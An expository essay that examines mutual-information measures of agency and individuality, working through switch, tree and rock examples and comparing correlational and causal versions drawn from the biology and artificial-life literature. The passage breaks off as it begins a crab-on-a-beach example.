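# Mutual information between a system's present and future states as a test of agency and of where an agent ends

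## The proposal: an agent is a system whose present state predicts its future state

In ordinary use, an agent is something that acts, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or a robot. Many theories of what separates agents from the rest of the world start from goals, beliefs or choices. One family of proposals in theoretical biology and artificial life (the study of life-like systems in software, machines and chemistry) starts from prediction instead. On this view, a system is an agent, or at least an individual, to the degree that its present state carries information about its next state. To measure this, an observer records the system's state at many pairs of successive moments and calculates how much the earlier state narrows down the later one.

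The proposal's value depends on whether self-prediction is enough for agency and on who chooses the system's boundary. The present state of a rock in a field predicts its future state very well, so self-prediction alone may not be enough. The calculation also can't begin until someone has divided the world into a system and an environment, which is awkward for a theory meant to discover where agents are.

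### Entropy, mutual information and the ensemble

The state of a system at a given moment is the value of everything the observer has chosen to record about it, such as heads or tails for a coin, or a list of chemical concentrations for a cell. The environment is everything else in the world under study. $S_t$ and $E_t$ denote the states of the system and the environment at time $t$.

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory in 1948, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

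$$H(S) = -\sum_i P(s_i)\log_2 P(s_i)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a card, the card carries 1 bit about the coin, while a second coin tossed separately carries 0. Mutual information is symmetric (the coin also carries 1 bit about the card), so it doesn't show which variable caused which.

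Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X,Z)$, is the information $X$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$. If two cards show the same result, the second provides 0 bits about it to someone who has read the first. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose you toss two fair coins and $Y$ records whether they match. Either coin alone provides no information about $Y$, but once you have seen one coin, the other provides a full bit. This joint information is called synergy.

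All these numbers are properties of a probability distribution, so nobody can compute them for one coin at one moment. They require an ensemble, the collection of cases or moments that the probabilities describe. Suppose a coin lies untouched on a table overnight. If the ensemble is this one coin on successive nights, always heads up, its entropy is 0 and its evening state carries 0 bits about its morning state. If the ensemble is a thousand such coins, half of them heads up, the evening state carries 1 bit about the morning state, though nothing about the original coin has changed. A figure for self-prediction is therefore incomplete without its ensemble. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a system that only ever has one state scores zero, however long it persists.

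### Two ways to divide the credit

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) gives the tidiest statement of the measures. In its model, the system and its environment each have a finite set of states. One rule gives the probability of each next system state given only the present states of the system and environment, and a separate rule does the same for the environment. These two rules are the mechanism. A starting distribution over pairs of system and environment states supplies the ensemble, so two observers who agree on the mechanism can still get different scores if they use different starting distributions.

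The quantity to explain is $I(S_t,E_t;S_{t+1})$, everything that the present state of the whole world tells about the system's next state. The chain rule, a standard identity of information theory, allows two ways of splitting it:

$$I(S_t,E_t;S_{t+1}) = I(S_t;S_{t+1}) + I(E_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

$$I(S_t,E_t;S_{t+1}) = I(E_t;S_{t+1}) + I(S_t;S_{t+1}\mid E_t)$$

The top line begins with self-predictability, $A^*$, the information that the system's present state carries about its next state. The remainder is the transfer entropy, $nC$, the new information that enters the system from the environment in one step. The bottom line begins with heteronomy, the information that the environment's present state carries about the system's next state. The remainder there is conditional self-predictability, $A$, the information about the next state that the system's present state adds to what the environment's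 already provides.

A tree shows how far the two splits can differ. Suppose the tree is in leaf from April to September and bare from October to March. The tree is the system, with two states, and the calendar month is the environment. If the current month is picked at random from the year, the tree's state next month has an entropy of 1 bit. The current month determines that state completely, while the tree's current state only partly predicts it, because five of the six leafy months are followed by another leafy month, and likewise for bare ones.

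| Quantity | Formula | The tree |
|---|---|---|
| Self-predictability, $A^*$ | $I(S_t;S_{t+1})$ | 0.35 bits |
| Transfer entropy, $nC$ | $I(E_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$ | 0.65 bits |
| Heteronomy | $I(E_t;S_{t+1})$ | 1 bit |
| Conditional self-predictability, $A$ | $I(S_t;S_{t+1}\mid E_t)$ | 0 bits |

Both splits add up to 1 bit, but they differ in where they count the 0.35 bits that the tree and the calendar share. $A^*$ assigns those bits to the tree, while the other split assigns them to the calendar and leaves the tree with zero. The chain rule allows both splits and gives no reason to prefer either.

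The length of the time step also matters. If the same tree is recorded daily, $A^*$ rises to about 0.95 bits because leaves rarely come or go overnight, while $A$ stays at zero. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical" but do not claim that anyone can know the right one in advance.

When the transfer entropy falls to zero, the system is informationally closed. The environment can still affect the system to any degree, provided that the system's own state already predicts those effects.

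### From closure to agency

The history starts with a 2006 paper on closure in cognitive systems by Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. They held that cognitive systems reduce the flow of information from their environment by modelling it. A system can be closed trivially, by having nothing to do with its environment. They were interested in the case where the environment's past carries information about the system's future, but none that the system's own past doesn't already carry. They called this non-trivial informational closure and proposed it as a notion of modelling that doesn't require anyone to find an explicit model inside the system. The measure is the information that the environment's past carries about the system's state, minus the transfer entropy. In its simplest one-step form,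 this is heteronomy minus $nC$, which by the two splits above equals $A^* - A$.

*Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) tested the measure on a system that undoubtedly learns. The system keeps a running count of the outcomes of a repeated random event, such as tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. These counts are all a statistician needs to update a belief about the bias. The closure score is the entropy of the count minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, the score is 0 bits after one toss and half a bit after two, and it then grows without limit. The system never becomes closed, because each toss brings in as much new information as the last.

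Biehl and Kanai regard the result as a sanity check that the measure passes. This is a fair check on a measure of modelling, but the result is less reassuring for a theory of agency, because the update rule only adds one to a column. A handheld tally counter, which is hardly an agent, could do the same.

The Leipzig group meanwhile moved from modelling to autonomy. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed what they called a tentative measure in a Santa Fe Institute working paper, and the journal version appeared as *Autonomy* (2008). Whether they credit the system with the regularities it shares with its environment depends on which one influences the other. If the system cannot affect its environment, any shared regularity must have come from outside, so the right measure is conditional self-predictability. (The original conditions on the environment's whole history, whereas the 2020 formula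 uses only its present state.) If the system fully controls its environment, it produced the regularities there, and subtracting them would penalise the system for that control, so the right measure is plain $A^*$.

In most interesting systems, influence runs both ways, and correlations alone cannot settle the matter. The abstract of the journal version adds a "causal" measure for cases in which the observer knows how system and environment interact. Even then, according to the abstract, synergy remains a problem, because neither the system nor the environment has control alone. The group began by taking the distinction between system and environment for granted, but their analysis led them to question it. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, a short institute report under the same title, adds that autonomy in this sense is closely related to memory, as one would expect of a score for information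 retained from one moment to the next.

David Krakauer and Jessica Flack then joined three of the four to study which parts of the world are individuals, whereas the Leipzig papers had dealt with how autonomous a given system is. They borrowed Shannon's picture of a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender and receiver can be phones in Madison and Madrid, or the same organism at an earlier and a later time.

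*The Information Theory of Individuality*, a 2014 preprint by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, used close-to-maximal transmission of information forward in time only to check that the observer still has the same organism in view. The 2020 paper takes such transmission as evidence for individuality. This is a larger claim, because the earlier check presupposes an organism, while the later criterion is supposed to establish that there is one. The 2020 paper gives no numerical threshold for "close to maximal". It treats individuality as a matter of degree and names three forms of it after $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$.

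The boldest wording of the proposal comes from *ACI#6*, a post by Akira Pyinya on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality. ACI stands for Algorithmic Common Intelligence, which an earlier post, *Beyond Rewards and Values*, introduced as a model of intelligence that behaves the same way as a set of examples and doesn't need rewards.

Pyinya defines four terms for any two objects $X$ and $Y$. The memory that $X$ has of $Y$ is the mutual information between the present state of $X$ and a past state of $Y$. Prophecy replaces the past state of $Y$ with a future one. The autonomy of $X$ is its prophecy about itself, and its heteronomy from $Y$ is the prophecy that $Y$ has about $X$. Autonomy and heteronomy match $A^*$ and $I(E_t;S_{t+1})$, except that the interval can have any length and $Y$ can be any object, even one that overlaps with $X$. An object with "considerable autonomy"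 can count as an individual or an agent, and the permanent loss of autonomy is its death.

The definitions are loose because they don't specify an ensemble or give a value for "considerable". Autonomy and heteronomy also aren't shares of a whole. The tree above scores 0.35 on one and 1 on the other, although only 1 bit was available. Prophecy covers both forecasting and control. A person's state this evening may carry information about tomorrow's room temperature because the person has read the weather report or set the thermostat. *ACI#6* acknowledges this and holds that neither reading should be preferred in general.

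### The case for the proposal

Biologists usually identify individuals by features such as a membrane, an immune system that distinguishes self from non-self, the capacity to replicate, or being a unit of selection. Krakauer and colleagues regard these features as derivative. A cell wall may be just one way of holding together, and a definition based on it would miss anything that holds together differently. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus cannot copy itself without a host cell's machinery, yet both have an identity that lasts. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must find its individuals from measurements alone, with almost no idea of what life there is like. The visitors could look for collections of variables that carry information about themselves forward in time.

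Unlike a yes-or-no definition, the approach also allows individuals to differ in their degree of individuality, to be nested, as organelles are in cells and cells in bodies, and to exist at the level of a society or a technology. In this proposal, the idea also has a deeper basis in thermodynamics, since entropy measured disorder in physics before it measured uncertainty in communication, and a system whose present state continues to predict its future state maintains its order.

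The 2020 paper describes a search in which an observer proposes ways to divide the measurements into system and environment, computes the scores for each, keeps the divisions that do well, and checks whether cells, organisms and populations are among them. The search could fail in an informative way, which counts in its favour. The paper leaves the algorithm for future work.

*ACI#6* uses mutual information for a different reason. It says most formal models of AI treat the agent like someone playing a video game, separate from the world and connected to it by fixed input and output channels. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, so it is hard to say what "choosing" means for them. Mutual information lets an outside observer describe an agent without using that word. The paper introduces goals only afterward, as a name for rules that an agent appears to follow and other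 objects do not. For example, a body that has never been hotter than 1,000 kelvin, and would not survive if it were, appears to follow a rule against exceeding that temperature.

The proposal is attractive because it assumes neither goals nor membranes. A definition that assumes goals cannot explain where they come from, and one that assumes a membrane cannot identify an agent without one. But the proposal still requires someone to choose a partition, a time step and an ensemble.

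### Individual, autonomous system, agent

The literature often switches between the terms "individual", "autonomous system" and "agent", although they mean different things. An individual is a unit that persists and that an observer can tell from its surroundings. A system is autonomous to the extent that it determines what it does next. The survey *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) informally defines agents as autonomous systems that act on their environment to fulfil their goals, which makes autonomy one of several ingredients of agency. Yet the same survey summarizes the 2020 proposal as "the more self-predictability, the more agency".

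Self-predictability does not always match what people ordinarily call agency. A good clock's present state is enough to predict where its hands will be, but hardly anyone would call a clock an agent. A goalkeeper's next position depends heavily on where the ball is, so the goalkeeper's present state predicts it less well just when the goalkeeper is acting most.

All four measures concern $S_{t+1}$, the next state of the system, and none contains $E_{t+1}$, the next state of the environment, where the effects of an action would appear. The system's effects on its environment can enter only indirectly, through the correlations they create between the two, and goals do not enter at all. The measures therefore bear fairly directly on individuality, and on autonomy once the question of credit is settled. Agency needs a further argument, presumably that a system whose state keeps predicting its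 next state in a changeable world must be acting to keep itself predictable. Krakauer and colleagues hint at such a link when they expect $A^*$ to be high in a system that largely controls its environment. But a high $A^*$ does not show that a system controls its environment, since $A^*$ can be just as high in a system that its environment leaves alone.

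## Two switches: the same self-prediction from different causes

A world of two switches is small enough for anyone to work out these measures by hand. One switch is the system and the other is the environment. Each is either 0 or 1, and both update once per step, at the same instant, from the values they had before. The ensemble is a moment picked at random from a long run. In all the cases below each switch spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Only the update rules differ:

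- In the keeper, the system keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips. The environment takes a fresh random value at every step.
- In the follower, the system copies the environment's present value, and the environment keeps its own value with probability 0.9.
- In the controller, the system keeps its value with probability 0.9, and the environment copies the system.
- In the mixer, the system's next value is the exclusive-or of the two present values, which means 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The environment is random.

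### Working out the scores

Given the keeper's present value, the next one is still a 90/10 choice, which has an entropy of $0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} = 0.469$ bits. The present value therefore removes $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of uncertainty, which is $A^*$. The environment is irrelevant to the system here, so conditioning on it changes nothing. $A$ is therefore also 0.531 bits, and transfer entropy is zero.

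The follower copies the environment's value one step late. Its successive values agree 90% of the time, so $A^*$ is again 0.531. But the environment's present value completely determines the follower's next value. The follower's own present value adds no further information, so $A$ is 0. The environment's present value provides the remaining 0.469 bits needed to predict the follower's next value, so $nC$ is 0.469.

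For the controller, $A^*$ is 0.531, calculated as for the keeper, and $nC$ is 0 because the environment has no effect on the system. The environment's present value is the system's value from one step ago, which is two steps before the system's next value. Values two steps apart agree if the system flipped not at all or twice, which has probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. A binary variable with probabilities 0.82 and 0.18 has an entropy of 0.680 bits, so the environment carries 0.320 bits about the system's next value (the heteronomy). The heteronomy and $A$ must add up to the same total as $A^*$ and $nC$, so $A = 0.531 - 0.320 = 0.211$.

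The mixer is like the earlier example of two coins and a record of whether they match. Neither switch alone predicts the next value, but the two together determine it, so $A^*$ is 0, while $A$ and $nC$ are both 1.

| Switch | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | Heteronomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Controller | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

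The keeper, the follower and the controller all have the same self-prediction score. A recording of each is a string of 0s and 1s in which each value repeats with probability 0.9, and the statistics of the three strings are identical at every length. So no measure computed only from the system's own history, even over longer stretches of time, can distinguish a switch that holds its value from one whose surroundings set its value.

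Conditional self-predictability correctly lowers the follower's score to 0, but it also lowers the controller's by 0.320 bits, even though the controller depends on its environment no more than the keeper does. The environment carries those bits only because the controller put them there. The 2008 rule in *Autonomy* therefore switches from $A$ to $A^*$ when the system controls its environment. Under that rule, the keeper and the controller both score 0.531, and the follower scores 0.

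The mixer can't affect its environment, so the rule would give it $A$, a full bit, and rank it above the keeper. The abstract of the 2006 working paper by Ay and colleagues makes no exception for such a case, but the journal abstract makes one by requiring that the environment not interact "synergetically" with the system. Anyone applying the rule also has to know which way the influence runs before choosing a measure, and that is much of what we would want to learn from the measure.

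### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The trouble with $A^*$ and $A$ is that each lumps together two kinds of information. Partial information decomposition, a technique that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate them. It divides what system and environment jointly predict about the next state into four amounts: information that only the system carries, information that only the environment carries, information that an observer could get from either one (shared), and information that takes both (synergistic). Krakauer and colleagues write their measures as sums of these amounts:

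$$A^* = \text{shared} + \text{unique to system}$$

$$A = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to system}$$

$$nC = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to environment}$$

$$\text{heteronomy} = \text{shared} + \text{unique to environment}$$

They interpret shared information as what a system has acquired about its surroundings through adaptation or learning, unique information as private memory, and synergistic information as a reflection of ongoing regulation. An organism should be rich in shared and unique information, so they associate organisms with $A^*$. They associate $A$ with microbes and other "colonial" individuals, which share little information with their environment and adapt by interacting with it.

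The four equations have four unknown amounts, but only three of the equations are independent, because the first and third add up to the same total as the second and fourth. Three equations normally leave the split undetermined, but they are enough for the switches if no amount can be negative. The follower's $A$ is 0, so its synergistic information and the information unique to the system must both be 0. Its shared information is then all of $A^*$, and the information unique to the environment is all of $nC$. Each of the four cases has a zero among its scores, so the same reasoning determines the split in every case, whichever definition of "shared" is used.

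| Switch | Unique to system | Shared | Unique to environment | Synergistic | $A^* - A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Controller | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Mixer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This fails for some rules. For example, both switches could start at random, with the system 1 at the next step only if both are 1 now. For that first step, $A^*$ and heteronomy are each 0.311 bits, and $A$ and $nC$ are each 0.5 bits. None of the four is zero, and the shared information could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

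There is a case for both ends of that range. When both switches are at 0, either one alone would have been enough to predict a 0, which looks like overlap. But the two values came from separate coin tosses, so it is odd to say that they share anything. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, distinguish the mutual information between two variables from the information that both carry about a third. Their definition of the latter, which uses projections in the space of probability distributions, is one of several that have been proposed. The journal *Entropy* devoted a special issue to the subject, reprinted as a book that opens with a survey by Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018), *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*. Krakauer and colleagues accept that the choice of definition "remains disputed" and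 use the decomposition to support intuition. Their measures $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$ don't depend on that choice, since an observer can calculate all three directly from the probabilities.

### How far does a system model its environment?

The last column of the table gives the one-step form of non-trivial informational closure, the Leipzig group's measure of modelling. It equals shared information minus synergistic information. Definitions of these two quantities differ, but the disputed part cancels in the subtraction, so every definition gives the same value.

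By this measure the keeper has no model of its environment, which is correct because there is nothing for it to model. The controller scores 0.320 and is also closed, since its transfer entropy is zero. It therefore formally counts as a case of non-trivial closure, though the environment resembles the controller only because it copies the controller. The follower has no memory but gets the highest score of the four.

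Requiring closure would disqualify the follower only when its environment is noisy. If the environment alternates strictly between 0 and 1, the follower alternates too, and its present value perfectly predicts its next one. Transfer entropy then falls to 0, and $A^* - A$ reaches 1 bit, the maximum for a single switch.

In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019) call this passive adaptation and credit the original 2006 paper with noticing it. They reply that real systems rarely observe their environment clearly, and that a system that runs a model can do better than one that copies if the environment is more predictable than the observations of it. A quick check with the alternating environment supports this. When the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the copying switch's score falls from 1 bit to 0.320, while a switch that ignores the sensor and alternates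 by itself, in step with the environment, stays at 1. The reply is therefore right about which strategy can score higher in a noisy world, but a moderately high score still doesn't show that a system is modelling anything.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless base a theory of consciousness on this measure. In their theory, a process is conscious if it is closed with respect to the whole universe under study and non-trivially closed with respect to its environment, and its level of consciousness is $A^* - A$. The controller meets both conditions, and its level would be 0.32 bits, which seems too high for a switch that drives another switch.

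The one-step measure can also fail to detect a system that learns. Biehl and Kanai obtained their ever-growing score for the coin-counting learner by comparing the learner's state with the coin's entire past. They also worked out the version that uses only the latest toss, which corresponds to $A^* - A$. This version equals the average logarithm of the latest outcome's frequency so far, so it is never positive. For a fair coin, the score is 0 after one toss and −0.5 after two, then falls towards −1, the mixer's score.

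This is because the learner learns the coin's bias, while the "present state of the environment" in this version is a single toss, and once the bias is fixed, earlier tosses give no information about that toss. Only synergy remains, because the old count and the new toss together determine the new count. Biehl and Kanai had hoped that the one-step score for a single sequence of tosses might indicate how much the learner's beliefs change, but concluded that in general it doesn't.

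Krakauer and colleagues suggest another interpretation of $A^* - A$, as a measure of nature against nurture. A high value would mean that the system carries information about its environment innately, and a low one that it has to keep acquiring that information. The follower is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, because it inherits nothing and gets each value from its environment at the last moment, yet has a higher $A^* - A$ than the keeper or the controller.

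### The two-unit model of Krakauer and colleagues

The 2020 paper has its own pair of switches, with values of −1 and +1 and adjustable couplings between them. Setting aside a constant bias term, the probability that the system's next value is $s'$ is

$$p(s' \mid s,e) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-2s'(\alpha s + \beta e + \gamma s e)\right]}$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the present values. The coupling $\alpha$ ties the system to its own past, $\beta$ ties it to the environment, and $\gamma$ ties it to the two in combination. The environment follows a formula of the same form with couplings of its own. All four switches fit in this model. The keeper has $\alpha = \ln 3$ and everything else at zero, which gives exactly the 0.9 used above. A very large $\beta$ makes the system a copier, and a very large $\gamma$ makes it a mixer.

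Krakauer and colleagues vary the three couplings and plot the measures, once with a random environment and once with one that has memory (its self-coupling is 2, so it keeps its value about 98% of the time). When $\gamma$ is zero, they find that $A^*$ and $A$ are easiest to detect at high $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where the two become indistinguishable. This is roughly right as long as $\alpha$ dominates. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and very large, the system keeps its value when the environment matches it and takes a random value when it doesn't. In a random environment $A^*$ is then 0.19 and $A$ is 0.31, so there is some synergy even without $\gamma$.

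As $\gamma$ rises, $A^*$ disappears except where $\alpha$ is high. $A$ becomes strongest where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are low, and $nC$ becomes almost indistinguishable from $A$. The mixer is the extreme case, where $A$ and $nC$ are both 1 and $A^*$ is 0. Krakauer and colleagues describe the change as organismal individuals giving way to colonial ones. One could equally say that $A$ has begun to reflect something other than the system's persistence, since a recording of the mixer looks like a series of coin tosses.

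The most telling comparison is between the two environments. When $\beta$ is strong and $\gamma$ is low, the random environment produces a high $nC$, and the environment with memory produces a high $A^*$ with low $A$ and $nC$. Krakauer and colleagues take this to mean that the system can adapt to an environment with memory, and that the flow of information from outside has become "internalized into the system". But a switch with a very large $\beta$ and no $\alpha$ is a follower. In the random environment it scores 0 on $A^*$ and 1 on $nC$, and in the other it scores 0.87 and 0.13. Nothing inside the switch has changed between the two runs. It is copying something steadier. (Networks that evolved to perform a task, which come up later, give these measures a less artificial test.)

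### Setting the switch by hand

Watching alone is enough to tell the four switches apart if the observer records both system and environment and looks at all the scores together, but this is partly luck. If we replace the 0.9 by 1 in the follower and the controller, and start half of many runs with both switches at 0 and half with both at 1, the two switches stay at the same value forever in either case. The recordings are then identical, and so is every score (1 for $A^*$ and heteronomy, 0 for $A$ and $nC$), so the observer has to flip a switch to find out which one controls the other.

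In the philosophy of causation, an intervention changes one variable while leaving everything else that feeds into the outcome as it was. *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* (Bourrat, 2024) bases a measure on interventions. Bourrat takes the claim that individuals "propagate" information to mean that a system's earlier states must help cause its later ones. If a system's surroundings merely rebuild it at every step, he considers it a reconstructed entity, not an individual.

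$A^*$ fails this requirement because the environment may be a common cause of both states, as it is for the follower. Bourrat rejects $nC$ because it describes a relation between environment and system, when individuality is supposed to be about the system over time. A switch that takes a random value at every step has an $nC$ of zero and doesn't persist in any sense.

He proposes instead

$$\hat{A} = I(\hat{S}_t; S_{t+1})$$

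where the hat means that an experimenter sets the system's state, so that it no longer depends on anything else. If the experimenter sets the switch to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the keeper and the controller both score 0.531, and the follower scores 0, because whatever value it receives, the environment overwrites it. This one measure ranks the three as the 2008 rule did, without a change of formula for different directions of control. Bourrat points out that *Autonomy* already contained a causal measure similar to his, and finds it surprising that the 2020 paper, which shares several authors with it, went back to correlations.

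The score depends on how the experimenter chooses the values. Bourrat mentions an even spread, the spread found in the population, or a "normal" range, depending on what one wants to explain. An experimenter who set the controller to 1 nine times out of ten would get 0.211 bits instead of 0.531. The controller's value of $A$ is also 0.211 bits, because once an observer knows the environment's value, the controller's two possible values have probabilities of 90% and 10%.

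The two switches are counterexamples to Bourrat's claim that $\hat{A}$ and $A$ are equal in the model of Krakauer and colleagues. The controller has an $\hat{A}$ of 0.531 and an $A$ of 0.211, and the mixer has an $\hat{A}$ of 0 and an $A$ of 1. Bourrat's argument uses an "adjustment formula" from the theory of causation. Experiments are often impossible, and the formula lets an observer work out from recordings alone what an intervention would do, given a correct causal diagram. Bourrat argues that in this model the adjustment amounts to conditioning on the environment's present state, which would make the two measures equal.

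The adjustment formula averages the *probabilities* of the next state over the environment's states, and the information is then calculated from those averages. $A$ is the average of the information calculated within each state of the environment. Both calculations give the same result for the keeper and the follower, which may be why the equivalence looks plausible.

Bourrat says that the two measures differ outside that model, for instance when system and environment can also affect each other within a single time step. His example is an animal, the weather and the animal's burrow. The weather affects the animal both now and later, so an observer should condition on it. The animal digs the burrow, which then helps keep it alive, so conditioning on the burrow would remove part of the animal's effect on its own future. $A$ conditions on the whole environment, including the burrow.

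Even the causal measure fails to explain the mixer's next state. If we set the system's state by hand and leave the environment random, the next state is still equally likely to take either value, so the measure attributes zero bits to the system. Setting the environment and leaving the system random gives the same result for the environment. Yet the two together completely determine the next state, so a full bit is attributed to neither.

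One can try holding the other switch fixed during each experiment. With the environment fixed at 0, the mixer keeps whatever value it receives from the system, and with the environment fixed at 1, it reliably flips that value, so the system's share is now 1 bit. By the same argument, the environment's share is also 1 bit, but there is only 1 bit in total to divide between them. This is presumably why synergy remained a problem for the causal measure in *Autonomy*. Better experiments won't remove the problem, because the experimenter already knows exactly how the mixer works.

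The same case is also a problem for a test that Bourrat proposes for evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. A new collective may hold together only because of some feature of its surroundings, which he calls a scaffold. To check whether the collective no longer depends on the scaffold, he would fix the environment in each of its possible states and see whether $\hat{A}$ varies. For the mixer, $\hat{A}$ is 1 bit either way. The mixer would fail only his other requirement, that $\hat{A}$ must first be high, relative to the entropy of the system, when the environment is not held fixed.

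In discussing these transitions, he adds one more quantity, $I(\hat{S}_t; E_{t+1})$, the information that the system's state, when set by hand, carries about the *environment's* next state. He expects it to rise as organisms begin to shape the conditions they live in, and he notes that Krakauer and colleagues discuss neither this quantity nor its correlational counterpart. The quantity is 1 bit for the controller and 0 for the other three, so it distinguishes the controller from the keeper, which has the same $A^*$ and $\hat{A}$ but does not affect its environment.

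## A rock: stability without agency

A rock has no senses or metabolism, but its shape today predicts its shape tomorrow very well. A commenter on *ACI#6* argued that a fairly constant object should have high mutual information with itself at different times without being much of an agent, and asked whether Pyinya could tell autonomy apart from stability. Pyinya replied that a stable object may also share a lot of information with other things. A rock's size and shape are stable, but its position and movement can depend heavily on natural forces and on what people do with it. Pyinya added that agency is more complex than this and left the rest for later posts.

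The reply suggests comparing how well the object's present state predicts its future with how well its surroundings predict that future, though Pyinya doesn't write this as a test. The comparison gives different results for shape and position.

### Shape

A single unchanging rock, followed over time, scores zero on self-predictability, like the coin left on the table. A rock should score low on a test of agency, but this one does so only because its state never changes, so there is nothing to predict.

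Suppose the observer studies a large population of rocks with eight equally common shapes, and every rock keeps its shape. Before looking at a rock, the observer has 3 bits of uncertainty about its shape. One look reveals its shape at all later times, so self-predictability is 3 bits at any delay. This is the maximum for a variable with eight values, even though no rock has changed since the previous calculation. A thousand distinguishable rocks would score about 10 bits, and a million would score about 20, because the score measures how varied the rocks are. Dividing it by the entropy removes the effect of variety, but then every population here scores 100%.

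Always following a single system through time would give an unchanging rock a score of zero and an animal a positive score, because the animal's state keeps changing in partly predictable ways. But this rule also ignores whatever stays fixed in the animal, including nearly all of its genome. In the 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues introduce the split that begins with $A^*$ under the heading "Genomic determination", so they presumably don't want a rule under which a genome adds nothing to the score. The rule would also give a positive score to a rock that warms in the sun and cools at night, because its temperature partly predicts its temperature an hour later.

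Bourrat's causal measure doesn't require choosing between one rock and many, because the experimenter supplies the variation. If someone carves a rock into one of eight shapes at random, it will still have that shape the next day, so even a single rock gets the full 3 bits. The rock also isn't one of his reconstructed entities, because its earlier shape helps cause its later one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) are unusually explicit about this dependence in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They write of "a distribution over rocks" rather than a rock, and they state that their measures hold only relative to a chosen division into system and environment, timescale and initial distribution. Any such score should be reported together with these three choices.

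### Position

Suppose a rock's position is one of eight squares on a beach. Each day, with probability one half, a wave picks the rock up and drops it on a square chosen at random, possibly the same one. Otherwise the rock stays put. The environment's state each day is either "no wave" or the square where the wave will drop the rock. In the long run the rock is equally likely to be on any square, so its position has an entropy of 3 bits.

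The rock is on the same square tomorrow with probability $\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac18 = \frac{9}{16}$, and on each of the other seven with probability $\frac{1}{16}$. The uncertainty that remains after seeing today's square is

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\log_2\tfrac{16}{9} + \tfrac{7}{16}\log_2 16 = 0.467 + 1.75 = 2.217 \text{ bits}$$

so self-predictability is $3 - 2.217 = 0.783$ bits.

The wave record alone determines the rock's next square on half the days and gives no information about it on the other half, when the record is "no wave". Heteronomy is therefore 1.5 bits. Once the record is known, the rock's present square adds nothing on wave days and all 3 bits on calm days, so conditional self-predictability is also 1.5 bits. The present square and the record together determine the next square, so the transfer entropy equals the uncertainty that remains when only the present square is known,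 which is 2.217 bits.

For the shapes, the same wave record is irrelevant, and the scores are simple.

| Quantity | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Self-predictability, $A^*$ | 3 | 0.783 |
| Transfer entropy, $nC$ | 0 | 2.217 |
| Heteronomy | 0 | 1.5 |
| Conditional self-predictability, $A$ | 3 | 1.5 |

So Pyinya's reply works for position, because the waves predict the rock's future position better than its present position does. But the reader had asked about shape, and there the reply fails, because the rock's present shape fully predicts its future shape and the waves don't help predict it at all. If an observer records both, and shape and position are independent, the columns can be added. The rock then has a self-predictability of 3.783 bits and a heteronomy of 1.5 bits, so it passes the test. Distinguishing more shapes would widen the gap.

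*ACI#6* itself describes a neuron in similar terms. A neuron has some autonomy over its metabolism, but the timing and strength of its signals depend mostly on other neurons. Pyinya concludes that we can think of a neuron as an individual, but that it is better to treat it as part of one when studying intelligence. He also concludes that different kinds of information call for different standards of autonomy. This is reasonable for neurons, but applying it to the rock makes the verdict depend on which of the rock's properties the observer cares about.

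Conditioning on the environment corrected the follower's score, but it makes the rock's score worse, nearly doubling it from 0.783 to 1.5. The increase comes from synergy. Knowing that there is no wave doesn't help predict where the rock will be unless you also know where it is now, in which case it settles the answer. As with the mixer, the 2008 rule would select the higher figure if *Autonomy* did not make an exception for synergy.

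The result for position also depends on what the observer records about the waves. If the observer records only whether a wave came, and not where it dropped the rock, heteronomy falls from 1.5 bits to zero, because the rock is equally likely to end up on any square whether or not a wave came. The waves still move the rock just as often, so Pyinya's claim that outside forces govern the rock's position remains true as a claim about causes. But heteronomy reflects that influence only if the observer records where the waves drop the rock.

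### The crab on the same beach

Now a crab replaces the rock and food replaces the waves. Each day, with probability one half, food washes up on a random square and the crab walks to it. Otherwise the crab stays where it is. The environment's state is whether food arrives and, if so, where.

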